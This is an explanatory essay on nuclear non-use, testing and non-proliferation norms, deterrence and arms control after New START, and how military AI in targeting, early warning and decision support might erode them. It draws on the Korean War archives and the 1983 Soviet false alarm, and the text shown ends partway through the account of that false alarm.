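# Nuclear Norms Between Rival Powers and Whether They Can Protect Arms Control as AI Is Added

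## Nuclear norms, arms control and where AI enters

Nine states hold nuclear weapons, and no state has used one in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Washington and Moscow later negotiated treaties that capped their arsenals and let each side check the other's compliance. States also developed less formal shared expectations, which scholars call norms, about what a state should and should not do with nuclear weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range forces, expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. If treaties lapse, can norms provide some of the restraint that treaties did? And does artificial intelligence, which armed forces are building into the systems around nuclear weapons, weaken those norms?

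Just Security's *What Lies Ahead for Nuclear Technology and Security in 2026* (2026) describes an order in which managing nuclear risk rests "increasingly on national judgment rather than shared rules". *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, is more hopeful. It reports that worry about AI has already produced some modest cooperation outside the old treaty formats, and suggests that rivals may find it easier to agree on AI's role in nuclear affairs than on other nuclear issues.

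### What a norm is

Finnemore (2017), in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms*, gives the standard definition of a norm as "a collective expectation for the proper behavior of actors with a given identity." The word "collective" excludes rules that only one government announces. On her account, Washington's complaints about commercial cyber espionage did not create a norm against it, and one began to form only when China, Britain and other large economies agreed to it. The word "proper" is equally important, because Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, hold that a quality of "oughtness" separates norms from other rules, and that others disapprove when a state breaks a norm.

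A law differs from a norm because it can exist where few people share the belief behind it. Finnemore's example is Saudi Arabia, a party to the UN convention against discrimination toward women. A habit is only repeated conduct, and a government can drop it without explaining itself unless it has become a norm. A state deterred only by fear of devastating retaliation might well fire if that danger passed, whereas a state following a norm would hold back even from an enemy unable to retaliate.

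In practice the motives mix, and Finnemore and Sikkink argue against treating norms and rational calculation as opposites. So it helps to distinguish two nuclear terms. The non-use norm is the shared expectation, whatever its basis, that nobody will use nuclear weapons in war. The nuclear taboo is the stronger claim that this norm rests not only on calculation but also on a moral prohibition that makes use close to unthinkable. One can accept that the norm exists and still doubt the taboo.

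Nobody can observe a norm directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for norms in the justifications that governments offer. When US officials explained why they felt compelled to keep using land mines in South Korea, they showed that they recognised an emerging norm against the mines. A breach therefore does not prove that a norm has collapsed, though a breach that nobody tried to justify would be a worse sign for the norm. Norm contestation, which falls well short of collapse, is open argument over what a norm means, when it applies and what counts as breaking it.

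### Three nuclear norms and one treaty

In *Navigating Disruption in the Global Nuclear Order*, a 2025 Nuclear Threat Initiative paper, Jaworek, Melamed and colleagues urge states to uphold norms against using or testing nuclear weapons and against their spread to more countries. The testing norm covers nuclear explosions, not missile test flights.

These norms differ in legal force. The best-known statement on nuclear use, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", comes from a 1985 joint statement by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, which is not a treaty. Restraint on testing depends heavily on national moratoriums, which each government declared for itself and can withdraw. The norm against the spread of nuclear weapons has a much firmer legal basis in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968.

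The NPT shows how a law and a norm can reinforce each other. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment describes the treaty's bargain in a paper printed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them, accept inspection and receive access to civilian nuclear technology. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promise to work toward disarmament. Inspectors account for the nuclear material on a member's territory, so a government that forgoes the bomb has some assurance that its neighbours are doing the same. The norm adds a restraint that inspection cannot provide. It makes building a bomb disgraceful, so a government is less likely to reconsider that option each time its security worsens.

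The same link can also weaken both. Just Security warns that more states could keep the technical option to build a nuclear weapon and treat their restraint as conditional. The regime would then lose its force without any state formally leaving it.

### Deterrence, and why rivals agree to limits

Nuclear norms have always worked alongside deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. The threat is believable only if a state has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. To preserve that ability, governments put missiles on submarines, on mobile launchers or in hardened silos, where they are harder to destroy in a counterforce attack, which targets an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities.

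Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. Suppose a state has 100 warheads and its opponent could find and destroy 50 of them in a surprise attack. The remaining 50 would be enough to ruin the attacker, so attacking makes no sense and the condition holds. If the opponent could destroy 98, it might hope that missile defences would stop the last two. The owner, knowing this, has a reason to fire early, before it loses its weapons, and the opponent knows that as well. Crisis stability is then absent, even if both governments would much prefer peace.

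Keeping nuclear forces ready to launch adds to the pressure. Russia and the United States keep forces that can launch within minutes of a warning, according to *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI, 2025). China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which leaves more time to discover a mistake.

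In arms control, states that remain rivals agree to limit their weapons or how they test, deploy or operate them. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), the treaties between Washington and Moscow limited the number or types of ready-to-use weapons. New START covered strategic weapons, those meant to strike an opponent's homeland. It left out tactical weapons, meant for use on or near a battlefield, and warheads in storage.

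Rivals want such limits out of self-interest, because without them each side must guess what the other could field and prepare for the worst. In *Inspections without Inspectors*, Morić and Korda (2025) expected the end of New START to have that effect, since both countries could then load hundreds of additional warheads onto their existing missiles and bombers. Limits also require verification, a way to check that each side is complying. New START relied on data exchanges, notifications, inspections at bases, and national technical means (a state's own satellites and other remote sensors).

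*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) treats verification as a trade-off between transparency and security, because information that shows a rival that a state is complying may also show the rival where to aim its weapons.

A norm may discourage a government from using, testing or acquiring nuclear weapons, but it cannot reveal to Moscow how many warheads are on American missiles, and it gives no one the right to inspect them.

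### The arsenals today

*Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a running count by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025, since updated), puts the world total at roughly 12,187 warheads at the beginning of 2026.

| Country | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
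| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |
| World | 9,745 | 12,187 |

The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they retired earlier. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) report that usable stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads in a year. They estimate that 4,012 warheads were deployed with missiles and aircraft in January 2026. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of those were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

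Chinese parity with Russia and the United States in warheads is still a forecast, although analysts now often speak of three nuclear "peers". SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) notes that even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter of the current Russian or US stockpile. However, Kristensen and Korda think China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either country.

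None of these figures is an official tally. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600 warheads, while Kristensen and Korda estimate closer to 4,400. That difference is nearly the size of the British arsenal, even though Russia's arsenal is among the most closely watched. Outsiders also have less information than before, because the declarations that New START required have ended and France announced in 2026 that it would stop publishing its numbers.

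### Where AI enters

Austin Long of MIT, in a second paper in the Federation of American Scientists volume, calls the popular picture of AI launching nuclear weapons by itself unhelpful and traces it to films such as *WarGames* and *The Terminator*. The nearest real case is Perimetr, a semi-automated system built by the Soviet Union. Once someone had activated it and certain conditions held, it would enable a launch with no further action by the leadership. Long can imagine a ruler who trusts neither a successor nor his generals wanting an AI version. China and the United States have rejected the idea, and several governments have pledged to keep people in control of nuclear use.

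AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* goes further and argues that using nuclear weapons will always come down to human decisions about politics and war. That may well be true of the final order, but the argument barely addresses the images, alarms and advice on which a person bases that order, which is where AI is being added.

It is hard to establish how far AI has entered nuclear command and control, because every nuclear-armed state keeps these systems secret. They comprise the people, procedures, sensors and communications that states use to warn of nuclear attack and to order and release nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda report a working assumption that AI mainly helps with maintenance, training and routine monitoring. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes the US, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to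 put AI into command systems for a "decision advantage" in a crisis. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, found official documents so uneven that she had to rely heavily on technical journals, media and industry reports. Of the three countries she surveyed, the United States publishes the most by a wide margin.

Experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists in February 2026 sorted the possible uses of AI into eight kinds. Some, such as predictive maintenance, have little to do with restraint between rivals. Four areas matter more for norms and arms control: intelligence and tracking, early warning, advice to decision-makers, and treaty monitoring.

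Intelligence and tracking is the most established of them. Long writes that the US agency that handles satellite imagery already uses machine learning for much of its first sorting, because there are too many images for people to go through. Those images are used for both nuclear and conventional military targeting. The fear is that faster sorting will expose mobile launchers and other hidden forces, and so erode second-strike capability. SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals to stay survivable in the near term and worries more about small ones.

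Experts disagree about whether using AI in early warning would raise the risk of false alarms. US warning of a missile attack combines infrared and radar data, and computers already do much of the processing. Long thinks AI could speed up the assessment by comparing a new signal with records of past launches, and that it would add little to the existing risk of a false alarm. Others at the February meeting thought it might raise that risk. One difficulty for Long's view is that the records come from tests and other ordinary launches, and nobody has data on a real nuclear attack. People interviewed for the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* listed greater confidence in warning among the opportunities and new routes to escalation among the risks.

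AI could support decision-makers in many ways, from organising files to recommending a course of action. The American president has the "Black Book", a binder of reference material for urgent nuclear decisions. Long imagines changing it in steps, first to the same pages on a tablet, then to pages with links to databases, then to a system that guesses what the president is trying to ask, and then to one that recommends a course of action with its pros and cons. Each step looks reasonable but probably adds risk. Language models, which are AI systems trained on text that answer questions, reason in words and can advise or act, make the later steps feasible. The usual worry is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. SIPRI adds that when users have too little time, this can happen even if they fully understand how the system works.

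AI might support restraint by helping to monitor treaties. Saalman cites a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing suggesting that AI could help supervise and verify nuclear facilities during disarmament. Morić and Korda propose replacing on-site inspectors with "cooperative technical means", remote monitoring that the inspected state agrees to assist. But software that can count a rival's launchers for a treaty can also help an attacker find them.

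### Kinds of evidence

A moral taboo, fear of retaliation or luck could each have produced eighty years without nuclear use, so the record alone cannot show how strong the norm is. Researchers can use theory to work out what each explanation predicts and where those predictions differ. Archives can show what leaders said in private when they considered using the weapons, but only for governments that have opened their files. Wargames put officials and officers through hypothetical crises, but the evidence is weaker because the players know that nobody will die.

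State behavior shows what governments do when restraint has serious drawbacks, but the same act can fit several motives. Survey experiments are better at isolating a cause because researchers change one detail of a scenario and compare the answers of randomly assigned groups, though few respondents will ever have a say in a nuclear decision. Simulations with language models record how a possible adviser behaves under set instructions, which is evidence about the software and only indirectly about the officials who might consult it.

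Technical calculations can bound how many launchers or submarines a given set of sensors could follow, but they don't show whether a leader would risk a country on the result. Verification studies can test whether a method catches cheating in a trial, though a rival may still reject the method. Official pledges show what governments are willing to promise in public about AI and nuclear use. Because a norm has to be collective, it matters who joins these pledges, who declines and how precisely the promises are worded.

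## Theories of why nuclear weapons have not been used since 1945

Deterrence is the usual explanation for eighty years without nuclear use. It accounts well for the United States and the Soviet Union from about the late 1950s, when each was becoming able to devastate the other, but less well for wars in which only one side had nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald 1999) bases a rival explanation on those wars. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam or the 1991 Gulf War, Britain did not use them in the Falklands, and the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using them. None of their opponents could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Nuclear arsenals also did not stop Argentina from going to war with Britain in 1982, or Iraq from attacking Israel and US forces in 1991. Tannenwald suggests that the governments of non-nuclear states like these may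 have felt safer because they knew how widely people condemned nuclear use.

### Taboo, tradition and convention

Tannenwald defines the taboo as a belief about nuclear use, which is separate from the record of non-use. Most obviously, the taboo forbids using the weapons first. It also shapes how people classify weapons and countries, so that nuclear arms become "weapons of mass destruction" and a civilised state is one that does not use them. A less welcome effect is to draw attention away from other kinds of destruction. In 1991 the American-led coalition ruled out nuclear weapons but wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems, which led to many civilian deaths.

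Tannenwald's evidence is what she calls "taboo talk" in the records of American decisions. Officials discussed escalation, targets and the supply of bombs, as they would if only material interests mattered, but some also thought nuclear use was simply wrong or feared that others would think so. In 1965 Samuel Cohen, an advocate of tactical nuclear weapons, briefed State Department planners on imaginary designs in which a nuclear explosion merely propelled conventional munitions. In one, the explosion would take place inside the United States. The planners rejected them all, and Cohen concluded that neither the type of nuclear explosive nor its location made any difference.

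Realists, who explain what states do by power and interest, reply that the United States held back in 1991 because it could win without nuclear weapons. Tannenwald accepts this but argues that the country had good conventional alternatives partly because stigma had already made nuclear weapons a last resort. Her argument is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because one could trace almost any practical reason for restraint back to the taboo. The theory also has difficulty with leaders who do not share the taboo. Tannenwald thinks Richard Nixon probably saw nothing wrong with using nuclear weapons and held back because the public and his own officials objected, so he treated the norm as one more disadvantage to weigh.

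Nina Tannenwald's 2007 book *The Nuclear Taboo* calls the taboo a necessary part of the explanation for non-use, but does not claim that it explains most of it, and allows for luck. Tannenwald also discusses a suggestion by James Lee Ray and John Mueller that the major powers had grown averse to war of any kind. If so, nuclear weapons went unused partly because there were no great-power wars. Smaller wars did take place, so she relies heavily on them as evidence.

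T. V. Paul's 2009 account relies less on morality. Goddard and Larkin (2025) summarise it in *Nuclear Shibboleths* as a practical tradition of non-use, in which states treat nuclear weapons differently out of habit and expect serious consequences if anyone breaks the tradition. A leader could follow this tradition without finding the weapons immoral. Such a leader might make a single exception if convinced that it would set no precedent, whereas a leader who held a taboo would still refuse.

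The economist Thomas Schelling emphasised the importance of a line that everyone could recognise. His Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (Schelling, 2005), described non-use as a convention, which arises as if by agreement although nobody has signed anything. The smallest nuclear weapons are less powerful than the largest conventional bombs, so size cannot separate the two classes. But once an army has used one small nuclear weapon, there is no obvious place to stop, while "none at all" is a limit that both sides can see without negotiating. Schelling found similar lines elsewhere, including in the Korean War, when Chinese pilots based in Manchuria touched down briefly on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets. This kept up the rule that their attacks began in Korea, and the Americans did not bomb their bases in China.

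Schelling thought that unwritten conventions are sometimes harder to destroy than written ones. John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, wanted to remove the taboo, and official policy in 1953 described nuclear weapons as just as available as other munitions, but the declaration did not make them so. Schelling also counted the growth of conventional forces in Europe in the 1960s as a form of arms control. Moscow denied that a war there could stay non-nuclear, yet it spent heavily on aircraft for conventional bombing that would have been useless in a nuclear war. Rivals can evidently practise restraint they refuse to acknowledge. But neither side had promised anything the other could verify, so each had to infer the other's intentions from its purchases.

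### Five mechanisms

Much recent research is about whether fear or morality explains non-use, and it often relies on public surveys. Goddard and Larkin consider this division too crude, because each explanation includes mechanisms that can work against each other.

Fear of retaliation can restrain leaders because the damage would be unbearable, even if retaliation is only a possibility. Alternatively, deterrence may depend on credibility, in which case the damage matters only to the extent that leaders believe the other side would really strike back. Eisenhower's threat of massive retaliation was frightening enough, but critics doubted it because carrying it out could have been suicidal. Few doubted that China would want to answer an attack on its territory, but experts worried that too few of its long-range missiles would survive the attack.

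The political scientist Robert Powell has argued that the more harm retaliation would do, the less credible the threat of it needs to be to deter an attack. Suppose a leader would gain 10 units from a nuclear strike and lose 1,000 if the enemy retaliated. If the chance of retaliation is above 1 percent, the expected loss exceeds the gain. If the leader would lose only 20 units, the chance has to exceed 50 percent. Retaliation can also come from the victim's nuclear-armed ally, or in a later war once nuclear use has become normal. Fear of retaliation may therefore explain more of the restraint in Vietnam than Tannenwald allows.

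Moral restraint includes both the taboo, which rules out nuclear weapons as such, and what Goddard and Larkin call noncombatant immunity, which rules out attacks that target civilians or kill them out of proportion to the military purpose. Most nuclear strikes would violate both, but an attack can violate one without violating the other. After the First World War, supporters of chemical weapons argued that gas killed fewer people than high explosives did, but gas still seemed illegitimate, partly because of its association with poison. Scholars disagree about whether a taboo can have exceptions. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery allow for them, for example when a state fears for its survival, while Harald Müller holds that a rule with exceptions is not a taboo.

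Goddard and Larkin's fifth mechanism is norm contestation. Leaders live under several norms, and the duty to defend one's country can conflict with the rule against nuclear use. Officials, officers and campaigners promote the interpretation they prefer, sometimes out of conviction and sometimes because it is useful. In the interview *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse*, Larkin and Goddard (2025) add that these arguments are often fiercest when uncertainty is high, as when a new technology arrives. Armed drones are one precedent. Once governments could strike individuals precisely and at little risk to themselves, supporters of "targeted killing" defended it as self-defence that spared civilians, and this unsettled the norm against assassination.

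The table sets out how each mechanism could fail and what it implies for precise, low-yield nuclear weapons, Goddard and Larkin's test case.

| Mechanism | Non-use fails if | Precise, low-yield weapons make use |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of retaliation | leaders think they could bear or avoid the damage | more likely |
| Credibility of retaliation | a leader doubts that the enemy would strike back | less likely, unless they tempt a state to disarm its opponent |
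| Moral taboo | people stop seeing nuclear weapons as a class apart | little or no more likely |
| Protection of civilians | a nuclear strike seems able to spare civilians | more likely |
| Norm contestation | enough people accept a justification for use | more or less likely, depending on who wins the argument |

### The test case of precise, low-yield weapons

The American B61-12 bomb has four yield settings, from 0.3 to 50 kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT). Its guided tail may bring half of all bombs within five metres of the target, compared with 120 to 200 metres for the 300-kiloton Minuteman III missile. Goddard and Larkin cite a 2009 calculation by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press that a US attack on China's missile silos with Minutemen would kill three to four million people. Precise weapons might cut the toll to as few as 700. That calculation assumes explosions in the air, which limit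 fallout, and China has built many more silos since. Goddard and Larkin also warn that any nuclear weapon used on a dense city would cause great destruction.

If fear of the consequences restrains leaders, precise, low-yield nuclear weapons are dangerous, because a president might expect a strike that killed hundreds to provoke little or no retaliation. James Cartwright, a retired general who had commanded US nuclear forces, said in 2017 that precision might make the weapons more usable. The same weapons are reassuring if restraint depends on credible threats of retaliation. Moscow might doubt that Washington would destroy a city in response to one small strike, but would find a small reply easier to believe. US governments have used this argument to justify new low-yield weapons. However, a force precise enough to destroy an opponent's missiles also gives that opponent a reason to fire first.

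The taboo covers a 0.3-kiloton bomb as fully as a large one, so a smaller yield should make little difference to anyone who holds it. An objection based on civilian deaths, however, weakens as the expected deaths fall. In *The Great Unraveling* (2018), Tannenwald traces this conflict to two moral views from the start of the nuclear era. US military planners judged a weapon by how it was used, while the anti-nuclear movement condemned the weapon itself. By making nuclear weapons less cruel, the planners also made them easier to use.

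Under the contestation theory, moral criticism of nuclear weapons could unexpectedly make some of them more acceptable. Campaigners for the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons condemn the weapons as inhumane and indiscriminate. Supporters of precise nuclear weapons can accept that standard and say that their weapons meet it. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter replied this way in the 1980s to Catholic bishops who had criticised deterrence. If such arguments succeeded, people might come to draw the moral line between precise and imprecise weapons, and Schelling's line between nuclear and conventional ones would fade. The theory's weakness is that it is compatible with almost any outcome. Goddard and Larkin concede that its link from norms to outcomes is indeterminate, and they recommend wargames to observe how players argue over competing norms.

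### Applying the mechanisms to AI

Goddard and Larkin do not discuss AI, so applying their mechanisms to it goes beyond their argument. Tannenwald offers one link to AI in her 2018 essay, where she warns that more accurate missiles and computer-aided sensing threaten second-strike capability.

Better targeting would weaken the restraint that comes from fear of retaliation, since an attacker would expect less damage in return. Concern for civilians might also restrain leaders less, because a commander who trusts the targeting expects to kill fewer civilians by mistake. Governments would probably make this argument publicly, as they have for drone strikes. Better targeting should not change the views of people who object to nuclear weapons in themselves.

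Faster decisions could make retaliation more credible, since an enemy has less reason to hope its victim will hesitate if the response is automated. The effect of speed on moral restraint depends on how that restraint works. Officials who weigh civilian deaths or public anger before rejecting nuclear use need time to do so, but where the taboo is strongest, officials reject it almost immediately. For example, when the US defence secretary asked about nuclear options in the months before the 1991 Gulf War, Colin Powell, the country's top military officer, replied, "Let's not even think about nukes."

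An AI adviser has no population to lose and no reputation to protect, so neither fear nor shame would restrain it. The person who decides still feels both, but the greater danger may be the options the AI presents to that person. The taboo works partly because officials rarely propose nuclear use and must justify it when they do. Software that lists every militarily effective option would put nuclear strikes back on the agenda without anyone having to argue for them. Developers could exclude nuclear strikes from the list. A language model might also reproduce the taboo because people express it so often in the text it was trained on.

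Blurred responsibility can make it harder for other states to condemn a nuclear strike. If a strike followed faulty advice from a machine, the government responsible could call it a malfunction and insist that it still accepted the norm against nuclear use. The victim would have to decide whether to retaliate for what might have been an accident. That doubt might prevent escalation, but if an attacker could count on it beforehand, the threat of retaliation would be less credible. Other governments might still reject the excuse and hold a state responsible for every weapon it launches.

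Which of these changes matters most depends on why nuclear weapons have gone unused. If the main reason is fear of retaliation, changes to targeting are the biggest concern, whereas machine advice and blurred responsibility are bigger threats if the taboo has prevented their use.

### How a norm erodes

Tannenwald writes that repeated violations erode a norm, though scholars disagree about how many it takes. Much depends on how other states respond. They confirm that the rule still holds if they condemn and punish the offender, but if they stay silent, the next government has less reason to fear the consequences of breaking it.

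The offender can also reinterpret the rule to allow its own conduct. Goddard and Larkin distinguish a limited challenge, in which a government accepts a norm but denies that it applies to the case, from an attempt to overturn the norm itself. Even the seemingly milder limited challenge narrows the norm if others accept the exception, without anyone openly rejecting it. *House of Cards* (Williams and Horschig, 2024) describes such a dispute over nuclear testing. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force, bans all nuclear explosions. Some people argue that explosions too small to measure are not tests, and Russia and the United States disagree about what counts as a violation.

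There have been no small violations to weaken the non-use norm. It could still weaken gradually through threats and reinterpretation, or break all at once. Schelling warned that a leader who dislikes such a barrier may cross it when little is at stake, to be free to cross it later. McGeorge Bundy, once President Kennedy's national security adviser, suggested that this was part of Dulles's thinking in 1954, when US officials discussed using atomic bombs to save a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam.

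### Could the nuclear norms fall together?

Amy Woolf argues that rivals have had to rely more on norms to manage their competition since New START expired, according to the Atlantic Council's *Woolf in Orbis on the role of nuclear norms* (2026). Williams and Horschig, writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argue that the failure of one norm could cause others to fail. Scholars often describe new norms as spreading in a cascade, in which each state that adopts one encourages others to follow. In a reverse cascade, a serious breach of one of the norms against the use, testing or spread of nuclear weapons would discredit the other two.

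Williams and Horschig assess each norm by how widely states accept it, how others respond to violations, how many states comply, and how far governments and institutions put it into practice. They judge all three norms to be strong overall, with the norm on testing the weakest. They acknowledge that this framework does not capture how the norms reinforce one another, so the case for a cascade rests on their examples.

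The best-supported link runs from the spread of nuclear weapons to nuclear testing. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea, which left the NPT in 2003, tested six times between 2006 and 2017. But a government that builds a bomb has a technical reason to test it, so these cases show governments ignoring two norms for one purpose. They do not show that a breach of one norm makes other governments care less about another. Pakistan tested only days after India, but it was reacting to a rival's breach of the same norm.

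The claim that nuclear testing leads to proliferation is mostly conjecture. Williams and Horschig write that it could happen but give no case in which a test led another country to build a bomb. They also note that no new nuclear state had emerged in two decades, a period that includes all six North Korean tests. The potential newcomers they discuss, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, would be responding to a neighbour's weapons. In polling they cite, 71 percent of the South Korean public and 34 percent of the country's elite favoured a national nuclear force. The elite may have more respect for the norm, or may only understand better the consequences of building a bomb.

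Nobody can show what would follow the use of nuclear weapons, because none have been used since the norm took hold. Schelling asked whether the tradition could have recovered if Truman had used the bomb in Korea or Nixon in Vietnam, and he answered that we do not know. Their use might have revived the horror of Hiroshima even more strongly, or it might have made the weapons seem militarily effective, especially if the attacker had struck only military targets.

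A common cause would also explain the same examples, and more simply. Williams and Horschig find that challenges to nuclear norms are closely tied to regional conflicts, and that Russia's suspension of New START correlates with its invasion of Ukraine. If one war leads a government to make nuclear threats, suspend treaties and hint at testing, that war weakens several norms at once, and strengthening the test ban would do little for the others. The norms can also conflict. Tannenwald notes that nuclear guarantees help keep allies from building their own bombs, and that a robust norm of non-use might make deterrent threats less credible.

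The Loop's *Nuclear norms under pressure* warns that breaking the norm against testing could raise the risk of proliferation or even nuclear use. That claim would need supporting evidence, such as a government citing another state's test as a reason to seek the bomb. MP-IDSA's *The Unravelling of the Global Nuclear Order*, a 2026 analysis from an Indian defence institute, argues that explicit threats are quickly weakening the taboo on nuclear use. Yet according to Tannenwald, nuclear threats were more frequent in the 1940s and 1950s, when the taboo was beginning to form.

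A challenge can also strengthen a norm if other states respond by defending it. AMC Insights (2026), published by Uppsala University, argues that norms are more resilient when they belong to a larger cluster of norms, which states can invoke to demand accountability. On this view, the connections that worry Williams and Horschig also strengthen norms. AMC Insights suggests tying non-proliferation to broader norms such as the protection of civilians. If Goddard and Larkin are right, doing so is risky, because advocates of precise nuclear weapons can also appeal to the protection of civilians.

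North Korea's nuclear tests come closest to showing whether a norm can grow stronger when a country violates it. The UN Security Council adopted nearly a dozen sets of sanctions, China reacted strongly to the most recent tests, and by 2024 no other country had openly tested since 1998. That record is consistent with a stronger norm against testing, although the other nuclear states may have had little need to test anyway. Condemnation did not persuade North Korea to give up its weapons, and the united response has since weakened. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the mandate of the UN panel monitoring the sanctions, and Williams and Horschig doubt that the Council would agree to condemn another test.

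## Archives, false alarms and wargames

If fear of retaliation restrains leaders, officials discussing nuclear weapons in private should talk mostly about how the other side might respond. If a moral taboo restrains them, some should call nuclear use wrong or refuse to consider it. Scholars have tested both explanations against the Korean War, in which the United States fought North Korea and China to a stalemate. Neither opponent had nuclear weapons, but their Soviet ally had first tested one in 1949.

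### Eisenhower and the Korean War

Dwight Eisenhower took office in January 1953 after promising to end the Korean War. On 31 March he discussed the war with a group of civilian consultants and the National Security Council, the president's main forum for foreign and military policy. The top-secret minutes, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Special Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953), show that he was tempted to use the bomb but had reasons to hesitate.

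Eisenhower began by explaining why a conventional offensive would be difficult. To reach the "waist" of Korea, the narrow part of the peninsula north of the front, the United States would need a build-up that the Russians would soon notice and answer with more Communist troops. The country would end up close to general mobilisation. He then raised atomic weapons, admitting that there were few good tactical targets but saying he thought their use would be worthwhile if it brought a substantial victory and a line at the waist. Later in the meeting Deane Malott, one of the consultants, argued for using a couple of them. Eisenhower replied that perhaps they should, but that the effect on America's allies would be very serious, because they expected Washington and Moscow to fight any atomic war on allied soil.

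In these minutes, Eisenhower and his secretary of state, Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons. Nobody in the minutes calls nuclear use immoral. Dulles conceded that the United States could not use an atomic bomb given world opinion at the time, and he wanted to start changing that opinion at once.

The minutes are better evidence for a non-use norm than for a moral taboo. They show calculation directly, since Eisenhower spoke about targets, Soviet reactions and allies. The evidence for moral restraint is indirect, but it comes from Dulles, who wanted the taboo gone and had little reason to exaggerate it. Schelling inferred from similar remarks that Dulles thought the restraint was real even though he considered the distinction behind it false. It is less clear how much of the opinion that worried Dulles was moral, since the allies' fear for their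 own cities was self-interested.

Eisenhower was tempted to use the bomb in Korea even though he thought the targets were poor. That is evidence against the simplest practical explanation for why it wasn't used, that there was nothing worth hitting. Small Wars Journal's *Nuclear Weapons and the Korean War* argues that the motives for using the bomb were stronger than most people now appreciate. Historians still disagree about how serious Eisenhower was, and the armistice of July 1953 meant he never had to decide.

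Valentine's University of Chicago dissertation compares different moments in the same war. It divides the Korean War into phases, from the outbreak in 1950 through the Chinese intervention and the stalemate to Eisenhower's arrival, and sets out what a taboo theory and a theory of military decisiveness each predict. The method is promising because the bomb's military value could change within weeks, whereas moral beliefs usually change slowly. If interest in the bomb rose and fell with battlefield events, calculation would explain more of the restraint.

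### Vietnam, and what archives leave out

By the time of the Vietnam War, officials found it harder even to study nuclear use. In early 1968 North Vietnamese forces besieged a US Marine base at Khe Sanh, and General William Westmoreland, the American commander, set up a small group to look at nuclear options. Washington told him to stop because it feared the press would find out. Fifteen years earlier Eisenhower had discussed the same subject with visiting businessmen. *Nuclear Weapons & the Vietnam War* (Tannenwald, 2003) examines military, political and normative constraints on American decisions. Khe Sanh best fits the political and normative ones, though it shows only that officials feared public anger, not whether they shared it.

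Even a candid document may not show why it was written. In 1966 four physicists who advised the Pentagon studied the possible use of tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam and concluded that the weapons would bring no decisive advantage. They took up the question because they were alarmed that anyone was considering it, but they kept to military arguments, such as the vulnerability of American bases if the enemy replied in kind. A researcher who counted moral statements in their report would miss that motive.

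Minutes are also summaries. The official Everett Gleason wrote up the March 1953 meeting a week later. Scholars also have far better access to American files than to Soviet or Chinese ones, so their conclusions about "leaders" are often about only a few American administrations.

A more basic problem is that every crisis since 1945 has ended without nuclear use. Researchers have no failures to compare with the successes, so anything common to those crises can look like a cause of restraint. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki is a poor comparison because there was no norm to break and no enemy that could retaliate in kind. Historians can compare how close officials came to using nuclear weapons in each crisis, but those comparisons depend on judgement.

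Restraint could also fail without anyone deciding to break the norm. The taboo is mainly against using nuclear weapons first, and a leader who believes enemy missiles are already in flight would see a launch as retaliation. False alarms are therefore a separate test of restraint that involves warning officers more than presidents.

### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm went off in a bunker south of Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command. His centre checked warnings from new satellites that watched American missile fields. Soviet ground radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon, which gave leaders perhaps 15 minutes to respond. The satellites could double that time by detecting the heat of a missile's exhaust soon after launch.

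The system reported one launch from the United States, then another, and eventually five. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, offer a likely cause. The satellite on duty, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 kilometres up. Soviet designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the sunlight reflected from the Earth. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and the missile field at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana lined up. High clouds over the base could then reflect sunlight straight into the infrared sensors. As different clouds reflected the sunlight, the computer counted more launches.

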